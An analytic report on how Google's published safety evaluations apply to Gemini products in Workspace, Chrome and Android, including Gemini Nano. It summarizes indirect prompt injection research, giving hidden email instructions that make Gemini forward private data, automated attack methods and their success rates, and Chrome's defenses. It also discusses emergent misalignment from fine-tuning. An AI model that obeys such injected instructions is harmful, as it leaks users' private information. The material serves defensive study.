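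Administrators learn little about safety when Google replaces a model. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3 Pro for Gemini app* (2025) told them that their existing controls applied to the new model and that users would receive it automatically. The notice praised the model's reasoning but gave no safety results and mentioned no way to keep the previous model. If a hospital had spent October checking how the app handled its discharge letters, it would have had to start again in November. Its administrators could still look up the model card because they knew the new model's name. If Google replaced the model that summarizes Gmail threads and didn't name the new one, they wouldn't know which card to look up.

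Google gives administrators much more information about how Gemini handles data. They can switch Gemini off in individual apps, stop it from searching Drive or Gmail for background, decide how long it keeps conversations and inspect logs of its use. Gemini retrieves only what the user already has permission to open. Google also lists certifications from outside auditors, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. This certification does not show how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level (CCL), and the page contains no Framework results.

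The published Framework results may well apply to Workspace anyway, for the same reasons as in Search, but customers can't find out which results those are.

### The browsing agent in Chrome

Gemini in Chrome answers questions about the page a user has open. In January 2026, Google added auto browse, an agent that carries out whole tasks on the web. Google's *The new era of browsing* gives examples such as comparing hotel prices across several dates, filing expense reports and filling in a form with details from a PDF. With the user's permission, the agent can sign in to websites through Google Password Manager. The agent clicks and types in the user's browser while the model runs on Google's servers, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026). Auto browse therefore doesn't depend on Gemini Nano.

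Google first offered auto browse only to its Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. By August it had reached those subscribers on Android, as Dsilva (2026) announced in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*. McNeal (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, that Google had extended it to AI Plus subscribers in the US and India. A Google vice president had just used it to complete a school-lottery form of more than ten pages. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities* that another Google assistant, Gemini Spark, can also browse in Chrome with a user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords.

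Google has named the model in Chrome, but only by series. In January it described Gemini in Chrome as "built on Gemini 3", and its *Bringing the best of Gemini in Chrome to Android* says the phone version is based on Gemini 3.1. Google called each its most intelligent model, which suggests 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. It put both through the full Framework assessment, so the evidence for Chrome is better than for Gmail. But "built on" doesn't rule out further training for browsing, and Google may have changed the model since then.

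Organizations also have less assurance about the security of Gemini in Chrome. Google acknowledges on its October privacy page that Gemini in Chrome is not yet covered by the security certifications that it lists for Gemini in Workspace.

### A specialized browsing model with its own card

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) describes a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google trained further to use a browser and control web pages and apps. The model receives a request, a screenshot and a list of its recent actions, and returns the next action, such as a click at a certain point. A program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

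For ordinary safety testing, Google relied on its evaluations of 2.5 Pro, although it also mentions red-teaming and reviews of the new model. In its Framework statement, Google DeepMind instead argues that the new model is "not in scope" for a Framework assessment because people can use it only through the Computer Use tool, which limits its capabilities to controlling browsers and mobile apps.

This is fairly convincing for biological and chemical weapons. A model that returns clicks and keystrokes is poorly suited to giving laboratory advice, and anyone who wanted it could have asked 2.5 Pro itself. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, because a browser gives access to many other systems. Cloud services, for example, let customers open a command line in a browser tab, and a model that controls the tab can type commands into it. The model may have been too weak to do much damage this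 way, but we can't conclude that from its restriction to a browser.

The card dates from October 2025, when version 3.0 of the Framework applied and a meaningful new capability was enough to require another assessment. Operating a browser is arguably such a capability. The card reports that the model completed 69.0% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark for web agents, against 61.3% for OpenAI's agent. It gives no score for ordinary 2.5 Pro, so readers can't tell how much the extra training added.

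Google had already concluded that 2.5 Pro reached none of the CCLs it had tested for. It could have made a simpler argument by explaining why training the model to use web pages was unlikely to change that. This would have been an ordinary case of relying on earlier tests, and readers could have judged the argument on the evidence.

Google offered the model to outside developers and, The Decoder reported, was already using it in AI Mode and in Project Mariner, an experimental browsing agent. So at least one specialized version of Gemini ran inside Search on the basis of the scope argument.

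Google has since built this skill into its general models. Google's developer guide *Computer use* describes Gemini 4 and Gemini 3.x models that can operate desktop programs as well as browsers and phones. The scope argument can't apply to these models, because people can also use them without the computer-use tool. They fall under the Framework like any other Gemini model. This is better than exempting a specialized model, provided that Google's testers let the models control a computer.

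The old card also makes a useful comparison with what Google has disclosed about auto browse.

| | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Auto browse in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) | "Gemini 3" in January 2026, "Gemini 3.1" on Android |
| Further training for browsing | Yes | Not stated |
| Scores on browsing tasks | Three benchmarks | None in the launch posts |
| Framework statement | Not in scope | None for the agent itself |
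| Defenses against hidden instructions | Brief description | Detailed description |
| How often attacks succeed | Not in the card | Not in the security posts |

If auto browse uses a standard model, that model's card reports the Framework results, but not how well the agent works or how often websites can mislead it.

Outside researchers have had to combine documents about different models. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, covers the Gemini app in its entry *Gemini*. The entry draws on the Computer Use card for its section on safeguards and the 2.5 Pro card for its section on dangerous capabilities. It lists "None found" under "sandboxing", meaning measures that confine an agent so that its mistakes can't spread. Google may have such measures without having documented them publicly.

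### Instructions hidden in mail and web pages

A language model receives the user's request and the material the request refers to as one long text. Current models don't perfectly distinguish the instructions they should follow from the material they should only read. Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in an email, a web page or a calendar invitation, a technique called indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker never talks to the model.

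The Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who regularly asks Gemini to summarize unread emails. An attacker sends this person an email containing a hidden instruction to forward private messages to the attacker's address. Gemini retrieves the email along with the others, and if it mistakes the instruction for a request from the user, it forwards the messages.

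A capability test of the bare model can't measure this risk, because it shows how much the model could help someone who wants to do harm. Here the user is honest, and the harmful act can be as simple as sending the wrong email, which takes no special knowledge. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem, because forwarding a message is a normal request. The possible damage also depends on the product, since an assistant that can only read mail gives an attacker far fewer ways to extract information than one that can also send mail.

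Google's usual argument that a stronger model's safety results also cover a weaker one fails here too. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. They also warn against assuming that a model is secure because it follows instructions poorly. A good result for one Gemini model is therefore weak evidence about another, whichever is stronger.

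### How Google tested Gemini against these attacks

Shi and colleagues invented thousands of conversations in which a user had mentioned a passport number, a social security number or a password reset code. The user then asked Gemini to summarize an email or calendar invitation that contained the attacker's text. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini called the function that would send the private information to the attacker, not if it just described doing so.

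The attacker had to write a single text that worked across many conversations without knowing what was in them. For each scenario, the researchers created 2,000 prompts, used some to develop the attack and measured its success on others. They automated the attacks in three main ways:

- In the actor-critic attack, one model proposes a text and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to comply.
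- In beam search, a program adds random characters to a plain request and keeps those that make compliance more likely.
- In the tree attack, a model tries many rewordings and keeps those that bring Gemini's response closest to the desired function call. This method needs only Gemini's visible responses.

In every scenario, at least one of the three methods succeeded in more than 70% of conversations against Gemini 2.0 without special defenses. Developing a highly successful text with either of the first two methods cost less than $10. The researchers then used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5, pairing each with a response that ignored the hidden instruction and did what the user had asked. They included the email function in this training but left out the calendar function to test whether the training would carry over to a new tool.

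The table shows how often the best text from each method obtained a passport number. All the results are for Flash models.

| Attack | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Tree | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

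The attacks' average success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. Training nearly eliminated the attacks that relied on random characters, even on the calendar, but hardly affected the tree attack there. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability partly explains why attacks in ordinary language remained effective.

They also show that testing a new model with old attacks can make it look much more secure than it is. When they reused a large set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5, but a real attacker would develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5. A published score can therefore become too optimistic as attackers learn what works, even if Google changes nothing.

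The most important result for products came from a much simpler defense, a warning at the end of the prompt, after the retrieved material, not to reveal private information. It cut the success rate of the tree attack on the calendar against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. The attack's success rate could therefore differ by a factor of 15 between two products with identical weights because of an instruction that users never see. The warning would be hard to use everywhere, though, since people sometimes want an assistant to share their details, for instance with a travel agent.

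Even 6.2% could be a lot for an attacker who can send the same email to many people. If 10,000 recipients were in the simulated situation, the attacker would get about 620 passport numbers. The real figure should be much lower, because the tests assume that the assistant always retrieves the malicious text and that the private information is already in the conversation. The researchers also tested the model directly, without the other protections in Google's products, and Google has since replaced both models. The figures are good evidence that a model needs outside protection, but they don't show how often an attack on Gmail or Chrome would succeed today.

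### How Chrome limits a hijacked agent

Google describes its protection for Chrome in some detail in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), which calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to browsing agents. The injected instructions can come from a malicious website, an advertisement or a user review on a legitimate shop's page.

Google has trained Gemini, the model that plans the agent's actions, on known attacks, and Chrome marks web content so that the model gives it less weight than the user's instructions. A separate classifier checks every page for hidden instructions while the agent works. Neither the model nor the classifier is reliable enough alone, so Google also restricts what the agent can do if an attack gets through.

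A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before the browser carries it out. It receives a description of the action but none of the web page's unfiltered content, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If someone asks for a T-shirt and the agent tries to open their bank account, the critic should veto the action. An attack that stays close to the task would be harder to catch. If a hidden instruction only made the agent choose an overpriced T-shirt from the attacker's shop, the action would look like what the user had asked for.

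Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. In the full design, the browser keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Parker acknowledges that Google began with a simpler version that tracked only the second list. The agent also has to ask the user before it opens certain sensitive sites or signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Before purchases and messages, it "will try to pause", a weaker promise that depends partly on a model recognizing the situation.

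Google tests these defenses by generating malicious websites and measuring how often they mislead the agent. Parker says engineers use this rate to judge each change they make, but doesn't publish it. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes largely the same defenses for business customers and adds that companies can apply their data-protection rules to agents as well as employees. It doesn't give a success rate either, though it mentions the aim of making the defenses "ironclad". Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious flaws, which is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously, but this doesn't show the public how often attacks work.

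Google describes Workspace's protections more briefly. It says Gemini checks for threats before it performs an action. If it finds any, it notifies the user and either leaves out the malicious content or blocks the action. The privacy page gives no test results for these checks, so it's unclear whether they work as well as Chrome's.

### How far the Framework's tests cover connected products

The Framework's promise to test models with suitable scaffolding and tools probably covers a malicious user of auto browse fairly well. Someone planning a cyberattack would get more help from a model with a command line and specialized software than from an agent that keeps stopping for confirmation, and the first setup is closer to what Google's testers use.

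The Framework has no CCL for how easily outsiders can take control of a model. When they hijack an honest user's agent, most of the likely harm, such as a stolen passport number or an unwanted purchase, is far from severe. The harm could become severe if one attack spread widely, for example if a hidden instruction in an email made each assistant forward that email to all of its user's contacts. But the cyber tests Google has described measure how well a model attacks other systems, so they would not reveal how easily the model itself can be hijacked.

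Access to mail could matter more for harmful manipulation. An assistant that can search years of someone's email could learn whom they trust and what worries them, and use this in its arguments. Most people would never encounter an assistant that tried to manipulate them this way, but Google's one-on-one tests with strangers can't measure how persuasive it would be.

The same applies to misalignment, since a model that pursued its own goals could do more with access to a user's files and accounts than it could in a chat window. Chrome's critic might help because it compares actions with the user's goal, regardless of why the agent strayed. However, Google also built the critic with Gemini, so both models could share a fault.

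Google can also add tools without triggering even the Framework's lighter check, as long as it doesn't retrain the model. The September update that let Gemini work across Workspace may have been an example.

In the Computer Use card, Google treated a tool as a reason not to test. A tool can restrict what users ask of a model while increasing what the model can do, so Google has to judge the effect separately for each risk. For a browsing agent, Google could reasonably rely on the restriction instead of testing for biological weapons risk, but still test the model with its browser for cyberattack risk.

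## Gemini Nano on phones and in the Chrome browser

Auto browse relies on a model on Google's servers, but Chrome can also download a much smaller one, Gemini Nano, and run it on the user's computer. Many Android phones also have a version of Nano, for tasks such as summarizing a chat or rewriting a message. Google doesn't appear to have published a Framework result for any version of Nano. The best public evidence about its abilities comes from Gemma, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download.

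### From the first Nano to Nano 4

Google introduced Nano in December 2023 as the smallest member of the Gemini 1.0 family. Its technical report on that family describes a version with 1.8 billion parameters for phones with less memory and one with 3.25 billion for phones with more. Google distilled both from larger Gemini models, training them on those models' output. It stored their parameters at 4-bit precision, so the larger version's parameters took up about 1.6 gigabytes.

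The next version could handle images and audio as well as text. Google DeepMind's 2024 product page *Gemini Nano* presents the Pixel 9 as the first phone to run it. Google calls the Pixel 9's version nano-v2 in its developer documents, but doesn't seem to have disclosed what it built v2 from.

In 2025, Google announced Gemma 3n, an open model for phones and laptops. Gonzalez and Shivanna (2025) explained in *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* that Google had designed the model's new architecture partly to improve Gemini Nano. Google (2025) later told developers that nano-v3, the version of Nano on the Pixel 10, had the same architecture.

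Nano 4 is more closely related to Gemma. McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, calls Gemma 4 the "base model" for Nano 4, which Google then optimized for Android. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reports that Google based the smaller version, Nano 4 Fast, on Gemma 4 E2B and the larger, Nano 4 Full, on Gemma 4 E4B. The "E" stands for effective parameters, which are the ones used for the main calculations. E2B has 2.3 billion of these out of 5.1 billion in total, and the rest sit in tables that the model uses only for quick lookups. E4B has 4.5 billion out of 8 billion.

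| Date | Version | Base model, as disclosed | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Nano, two sizes | Distilled from larger Gemini models | Pixel 8 Pro first |
| 2024 | nano-v2 | Not disclosed | Pixel 9 series, later Galaxy Z Fold7 and others |
| August 2025 | nano-v3 | Same architecture as Gemma 3n | Pixel 10 series, later Galaxy S26 and others |
| May 2026 (when observed) | "v3Nano" | Not disclosed | Chrome on computers |
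| August 2026 | Nano 4 Fast and Full | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | Pixel 11 series, Galaxy Z Flip 8, Z Fold 8 and Z Fold 8 Ultra |

The last row comes from Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026), which reported in late August that Google's developer documents listed seven phones with Nano 4. But Google's launch announcement, *The Pixel 11 series*, refers only to "the latest Gemini Nano model".

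More phones may have Nano 4 by now, but Google's feature announcements don't show which ones. *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026) announced on 10 November that Google was bringing its premium package of Android AI features to the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27. 9to5Google reported in August that the package requires nano-v3 or later, so the Pixel 10 could have qualified with the model it already had.

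### Delivery through Android and Chrome

Android apps share one copy of Nano through AICore, a system service that runs each app's request on the phone and returns the answer. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, a guide for app developers, lists ready-made functions for summarizing, proofreading and rewriting text, and for describing images. It also lists a Prompt API, which lets an app send Nano any instructions. AICore accepts requests only from the app the user has open and limits how many each app can make. Google makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps.

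On computers, Chrome downloads and manages Gemini Nano itself. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the download normally starts when a website first calls a function that needs Nano. Chrome tests the computer's graphics chip and then chooses a version with about 4 billion parameters or one with about 2 billion. Some computers without a suitable graphics chip can run Nano on the main processor, and the weakest get no model.

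Many users apparently didn't know about this until May 2026, when news sites reported that Chrome was storing a file of about 4 gigabytes on their computers. Google replied that Chrome had offered Nano since 2024 and used it for scam detection and functions for developers, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. Chrome restores the file if a user deletes it without also switching off on-device AI (9to5Google, 2026).

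The same month, Google (2026) introduced a Prompt API in Chrome 148 that lets websites send their own text, images and audio to the browser's copy of Nano. A website can't find out which version of Nano is answering, although users can look it up on one of Chrome's internal pages. *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, by an independent developer, reports that asking the model doesn't help, because it gives answers such as "Gemini 1.0 Pro" and often answers that it is Gemma.

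That developer found two builds of "v3Nano" in Chrome, dated June and August 2025. The name suggests that the model is related to the Pixel 10's nano-v3, but Google doesn't seem to have confirmed that the weights are the same. Chrome may move to a newer base model, Gemma 4. In June 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) found a setting in Canary, Chrome's experimental edition, that runs the built-in AI functions on it. Google doesn't appear to have announced this change for the standard version of Chrome.

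### Adapters for single features

A single Nano model can do several jobs because Google trains adapters for some of them. According to *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025), Google prepares test examples for each supported language and scores Nano's answers with language models, statistical measures and human raters. If a feature isn't good enough, Google trains an adapter for it. Phones with nano-v2 and phones with nano-v3 should therefore both write summaries of acceptable quality.

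Chrome uses adapters too. It downloads the proofreading adapter only when a website requests proofreading, and it checks daily for newer adapters. Each new base model needs a new set of adapters, because an adapter's weights work only with the model Google trained them for.

Four features on four models (nano-v2, nano-v3, Nano 4 Fast and Nano 4 Full) could require up to 16 adapters. Testing each one for weapons risk would make little sense, since training a model to turn chats into bullet points is very unlikely to teach it virology. An adapter could more plausibly affect refusals. If every training example for the rewriting feature ended with a polished message, the model might become more willing to polish a threat. Chang and colleagues describe tests of quality but don't mention refusals or severe risks.

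### Published safety evaluations

Google DeepMind's index of model cards had no separate entry for Nano on 23 November 2026. The independent developer had looked for a Nano card in May and found only an unpublished web page, so Google may have planned one. The index does include Gemini 1.0, the family that included the first Nano. But Google published its technical report on that family five months before the first version of the Framework, so the report couldn't include a Framework result. Google has also released at least three newer versions of Nano since then.

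The card for Gemma 4 is more relevant. In it, Google DeepMind writes that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations" as the company's proprietary Gemini models. The reported results cover ordinary content policy. Google tested the models without safety filters and found few violations at any model size. The results don't include a finding on whether the models reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL).

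The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) adds that Google balances speed with "targeted safety testing" while upholding its commitments under the Framework, but gives no results for weapons, cyberattacks or the other domains. "The same evaluations" could refer only to the content tests, but if they included tests against the CCLs, Google has results for Gemma 4 that it hasn't published.

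Google had disclosed a little more about the previous generation. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that Google already relied on tests of more capable models and reserved in-depth tests of dangerous capabilities for models that might pose a heightened risk. Because Gemma 3 had improved at science, Google gave it multiple-choice questions about CBRN hazards and judged its knowledge of them to be low.

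Gemma 4 improved at science much more. Its largest version scores 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the largest Gemma 3 scored 42.4%. By Google's reasoning, there was a better case for testing Gemma 4's knowledge of weapons than Gemma 3's. Google may well have run that test, but it didn't report the result in either document.

Nano's size and the fact that it runs on a device don't fully explain why it has no card. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is Google DeepMind's card for another model that has "Gemini" in its name but was built on Gemma. Only selected testers can use that model. The card covers physical safety, including how often a robot collides with things, and reports no Framework assessment. Google argues in it that the model poses little risk of harmful content because it produces movements instead of text. Google couldn't use that argument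 for Nano, which produces text.

### From Gemma 4 to Nano 4

Without a Framework result, one can still estimate Nano 4's dangerous capabilities from those of Gemma 4. Google supplies only part of the argument.

| Step | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download Gemma 4's weights | Google |
| Nano 4 Fast is based on Gemma 4 E2B, and Nano 4 Full on E4B | Google |
| Google's later changes to the base added little dangerous capability | The reader |
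| The adapters for single features added little | The reader |
| E2B and E4B are themselves below every CCL | The reader |

The third step is plausible, because Google describes its changes as improvements in speed, battery use and quality. Google also told developers that whatever they write for Gemma 4 will automatically work on Nano 4, which suggests that the two behave similarly. But the quality improvements could involve further training, and Google hasn't disclosed its extent or content. The fourth step is easier to accept, since Google trains each adapter for a narrow, harmless task.

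Google's decision to publish Gemma 4 is evidence for the last step. The company released a version with 31 billion parameters, which is far more capable than E2B or E4B, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* acknowledges that releasing weights is irreversible. Google would hardly have released this version if it thought the model might have reached a CCL. The decision doesn't settle whether Gemma 4 reached a Tracked Capability Level, because Google released the model on 2 April 2026 and introduced those levels 15 days later.

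The Gemma 3 result also supports the argument for Nano 4 Fast. E2B scores one point higher than the largest Gemma 3 on GPQA Diamond (43.4%) but lower on MMLU Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning. If Gemma 3's knowledge of weapons was low, E2B's probably is too. This inference doesn't extend to Nano 4 Full, because E4B scores 58.6% on GPQA Diamond. For that model, the argument has to rely on Google's tests of much stronger Gemini models, such as 3.1 Pro, which was below the alert threshold for CBRN.

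Even without the last step, Nano 4 should add little to what an attacker can already do. Someone who wants to misuse this kind of model can download Gemma 4, train away its refusals and run it on a rented server, so they would have no reason to attack the copy on a phone. However, this doesn't justify placing Nano below a CCL, because Google's baseline for misuse is a world without generative AI, and so without Gemma.

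The argument is less direct for nano-v3, and so for the Pixel 10 and probably for Chrome. Google says nano-v3 shares an architecture with Gemma 3n, but doesn't say it shares the weights. Two models with the same architecture can have very different knowledge, because the architecture determines how the weights fit together and training sets their values. The independent developer guessed that Nano might be Gemma 3n with some further training.

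Nano-v3 seems to be weaker than Nano 4. Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) compared preview versions of two Nano 4 models with nano-v3 on a Pixel 10 Pro XL. When asked to solve 3x + 27 = 48, nano-v3 answered 8, while both Nano 4 models correctly answered 7. All three miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". A handful of prompts can't establish much about dangerous capabilities, but the result fits Google's claim that Nano 4 is better at mathematics and reasoning. If Nano 4 is well below the CCLs, nano-v3 very probably is too.

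### What the name "Gemini" implies

Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4 and, despite its name, isn't the phone version of Gemini 4. It was already on phones in August 2026, before Google launched Gemini 4 Argon. Google built Gemma 4 from "Gemini 3 research and technology", according to Google DeepMind's product page *Gemma 4*. That phrase could refer to methods, software or training data, and doesn't imply that Gemma 4 started from Gemini 3's weights.

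Google pre-trained each size of Gemma 4 separately. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists 4,096 chips for E2B's pre-training and 6,144 for E4B's. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), a review of Google's published training-data summary for the model, also classes it as a new model, not a fine-tuned one. Gemma 4 may still have learned from a large Gemini model's output, as the first Nano did, but Google doesn't name a teacher model in the technical report.

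This matters because the Framework counts two models as versions of the same model only if they share a foundational training run. Under that rule, Nano 4 Fast is most naturally a version of Gemma 4 E2B, and Nano 4 Full a version of E4B. Neither is a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Argon, so Google can't treat its tests of those models as tests of an earlier version of Nano. It has to argue that Nano is less capable, as it did for Gemini 3 Flash, which is much easier for Nano because the difference in ability is so large. The same rule means that any CCLs Argon may have reached are no reason to think Nano has reached one.

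Neither E2B nor E4B is likely to count as a frontier model, so under version 3.1 Google "may" assess them but doesn't have to. If it did, the same-model rule would mean that one assessment of E4B could cover both the open model and Nano 4 Full. Google would then only need to add a few sentences to the Gemma 4 card and state that the changes for Android made no material difference.

### Weights on users' devices

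Nano processes the request and the answer on the device. This protects privacy, but it also means Google can't monitor requests or suspend an account after repeated misuse, as it can in the Gemini app. Google can install filters with the model, but a person who controls the device can try to remove them.

AICore's limits don't solve this. They stop one app from using up the battery, and they apply only while a request goes through AICore. The phone's speed also limits an attacker only while the model runs on the phone. In Android Authority's test, Nano 4 Full averaged 5.3 tokens a second, so a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would take more than half an hour. An attacker could run Gemma 4 E4B much faster on a server.

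Google keeps some control over Nano that it doesn't have over Gemma. Chrome checks for a new model whenever it starts and replaces the old one in the background. If Google discovered that a version of Nano readily helped with scams, it could send a better one to most users fairly quickly. But these updates can't reach a copy that someone has moved elsewhere. Google hasn't published Nano's weights, but the independent developer found them in an ordinary folder, in a file named weights.bin. Running the file outside Chrome would take some skill because Google keeps the software that runs the model private.

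Websites could also misuse their access to Nano. A malicious page could use Nano on a visitor's own computer to write scam messages tailored to that visitor, and no AI company would see the requests. The independent developer reports that the public part of Chrome's code doesn't limit how often a page can call the model once it is installed, although the private part might. A scammer could get better text from a larger model, so the main reasons to use Nano would be to save money and avoid detection.

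The Framework recommends security levels for models that reach a CCL, to prevent anyone from stealing the weights and removing the safeguards. Higher levels are meant to keep out more skilled thieves. Rijo reported in September that Google had raised the level to "2+" for three types of dangerous AI. It is hard to see how a model could meet such a level while its weights are stored on more than 140 million Android devices, the figure McCullough gives for Nano. Encryption might slow down an ordinary user, but a skilled thief could buy a phone and work on it for months.

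Google therefore could not rely on safeguards to make a model on phones acceptable, the way it apparently does with Argon. An on-device model's safety has to come from lacking dangerous abilities, so the missing capability result matters more for Nano than the model's size would suggest, even though the result would very probably be reassuring.

### How quickly small models are improving

The argument that Nano is safe depends on the model being weak, but small models are improving quickly. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* compares the new models with the largest Gemma 3 model, which Google released about a year earlier.

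| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 67.6% | 60.0% | 69.4% | 77.2% | 85.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | 43.4% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1% | 44.0% | 52.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Terminal Bench Hard (command-line work) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |

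E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with about a tenth of the parameters, counting only effective ones. If Google repeated that improvement, a model small enough for today's phones would roughly match Gemma 4 31B around mid-2027. Two generations aren't enough to establish a trend, though, and part of the improvement comes from the one-time addition of a thinking mode, in which Gemma 4 reasons before it answers.

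The improvement is also uneven. E2B is well ahead of Gemma 3 27B in programming but behind it on MMLU Pro, probably because a small model can store fewer facts. This is reassuring about the risk from biological and chemical weapons, where an attacker would need a lot of specialized knowledge. Cyberattacks depend more on skills that small models seem to be gaining quickly, but E2B and E4B still fail nearly all the hard command-line tasks.

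Tools could make up for some of the missing knowledge. According to the technical report, web search raised the 31B model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, from 19.5% to 26.5%. It nearly doubled the score of the 26B model, which uses only about 4 billion parameters at a time, from 8.7% to 17.2%. Google doesn't report these scores for E2B and E4B. In April, it told developers that it would add tool calling and a thinking mode to the Nano 4 preview, so a test of the model without these features could soon understate what an app can do with it.

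Phones with more memory would have a similar effect. The compressed 12B model needs about 7.7 gigabytes for its weights. It would barely fit on a phone with 12 gigabytes, since Android and other apps need memory too, but a phone with 16 could probably run it. Moving from E4B to 12B raises the GPQA Diamond score by 20 points and more than doubles the score on the command-line tasks. Google could make this change with existing technology, and might still call the model Nano.

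None of these models alone would be cause for alarm, because Google has already released the 31B version publicly. That would change if Google put a model on phones that was clearly stronger than any it had released openly, or nearly as capable as one that had crossed an alert threshold, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in August. Gemma's public weights would then no longer be a guide to what an attacker could already obtain. Google would need to test the phone model, with the tools apps could give it, for dangerous capabilities before shipping it, because it couldn't recall the copies afterwards.

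## Experiments on whether safety results survive modification

Anyone who applies Google's published results to a product's model assumes that the changes Google made for the product didn't affect those results. Researchers have tested this assumption on models other than Gemini by measuring a model's safety, changing the model and measuring again. Several studies included Gemma, and most of the others used Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, because researchers usually need a model's weights to change it. Most of the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

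### Refusals after harmless training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests before and after the training, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Both models became more willing to help with the harmful requests, though less so than after training on harmful examples. The researchers suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse.

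Later work found the same effect in newer models, but its measured size varied between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets of 14,624 examples each. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case. But after four passes through one dataset, the share of requests the Llama model fulfilled varied by chance from 73% to 82%. A developer who tested a fine-tuned model only once could easily over- or underestimate the damage.

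The increase was much smaller when the Llama model trained on its own answers to the same questions, so new content seems to cause most of the increase. The researchers also used versions of the datasets without safety-related examples. If a product team kept such examples in its training data, its model would probably lose fewer refusals.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found the problem in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2. They trace it to a small set of directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Refusals depend on these directions, and ordinary training can disturb them. Their training method penalizes changes along these directions. Models trained this way still learned their new tasks, and attacks succeeded against them about as often as against the original models. Developers can therefore prevent much of the loss, but Google hasn't disclosed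 whether it tried to do so when it trained Gemini for Search.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a side effect of training that they called emergent misalignment. They trained models on code with security flaws, and the models began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the researchers presented the insecure code as educational, so it depended on what the training examples contained.

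*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and that a single adapter of the smallest possible rank was enough to cause it. If Google trained an adapter for one phone feature on bad examples, it could therefore in principle change the model's behavior broadly.

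Researchers can predict where the misalignment will appear. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained six models, including Gemma-3-27B-IT, on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then tested them on 822 prompts. Answers tended to be less misaligned the further the prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73. Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The scores come from a language model whose judgments correlated only moderately with human ones, at about 0.6.

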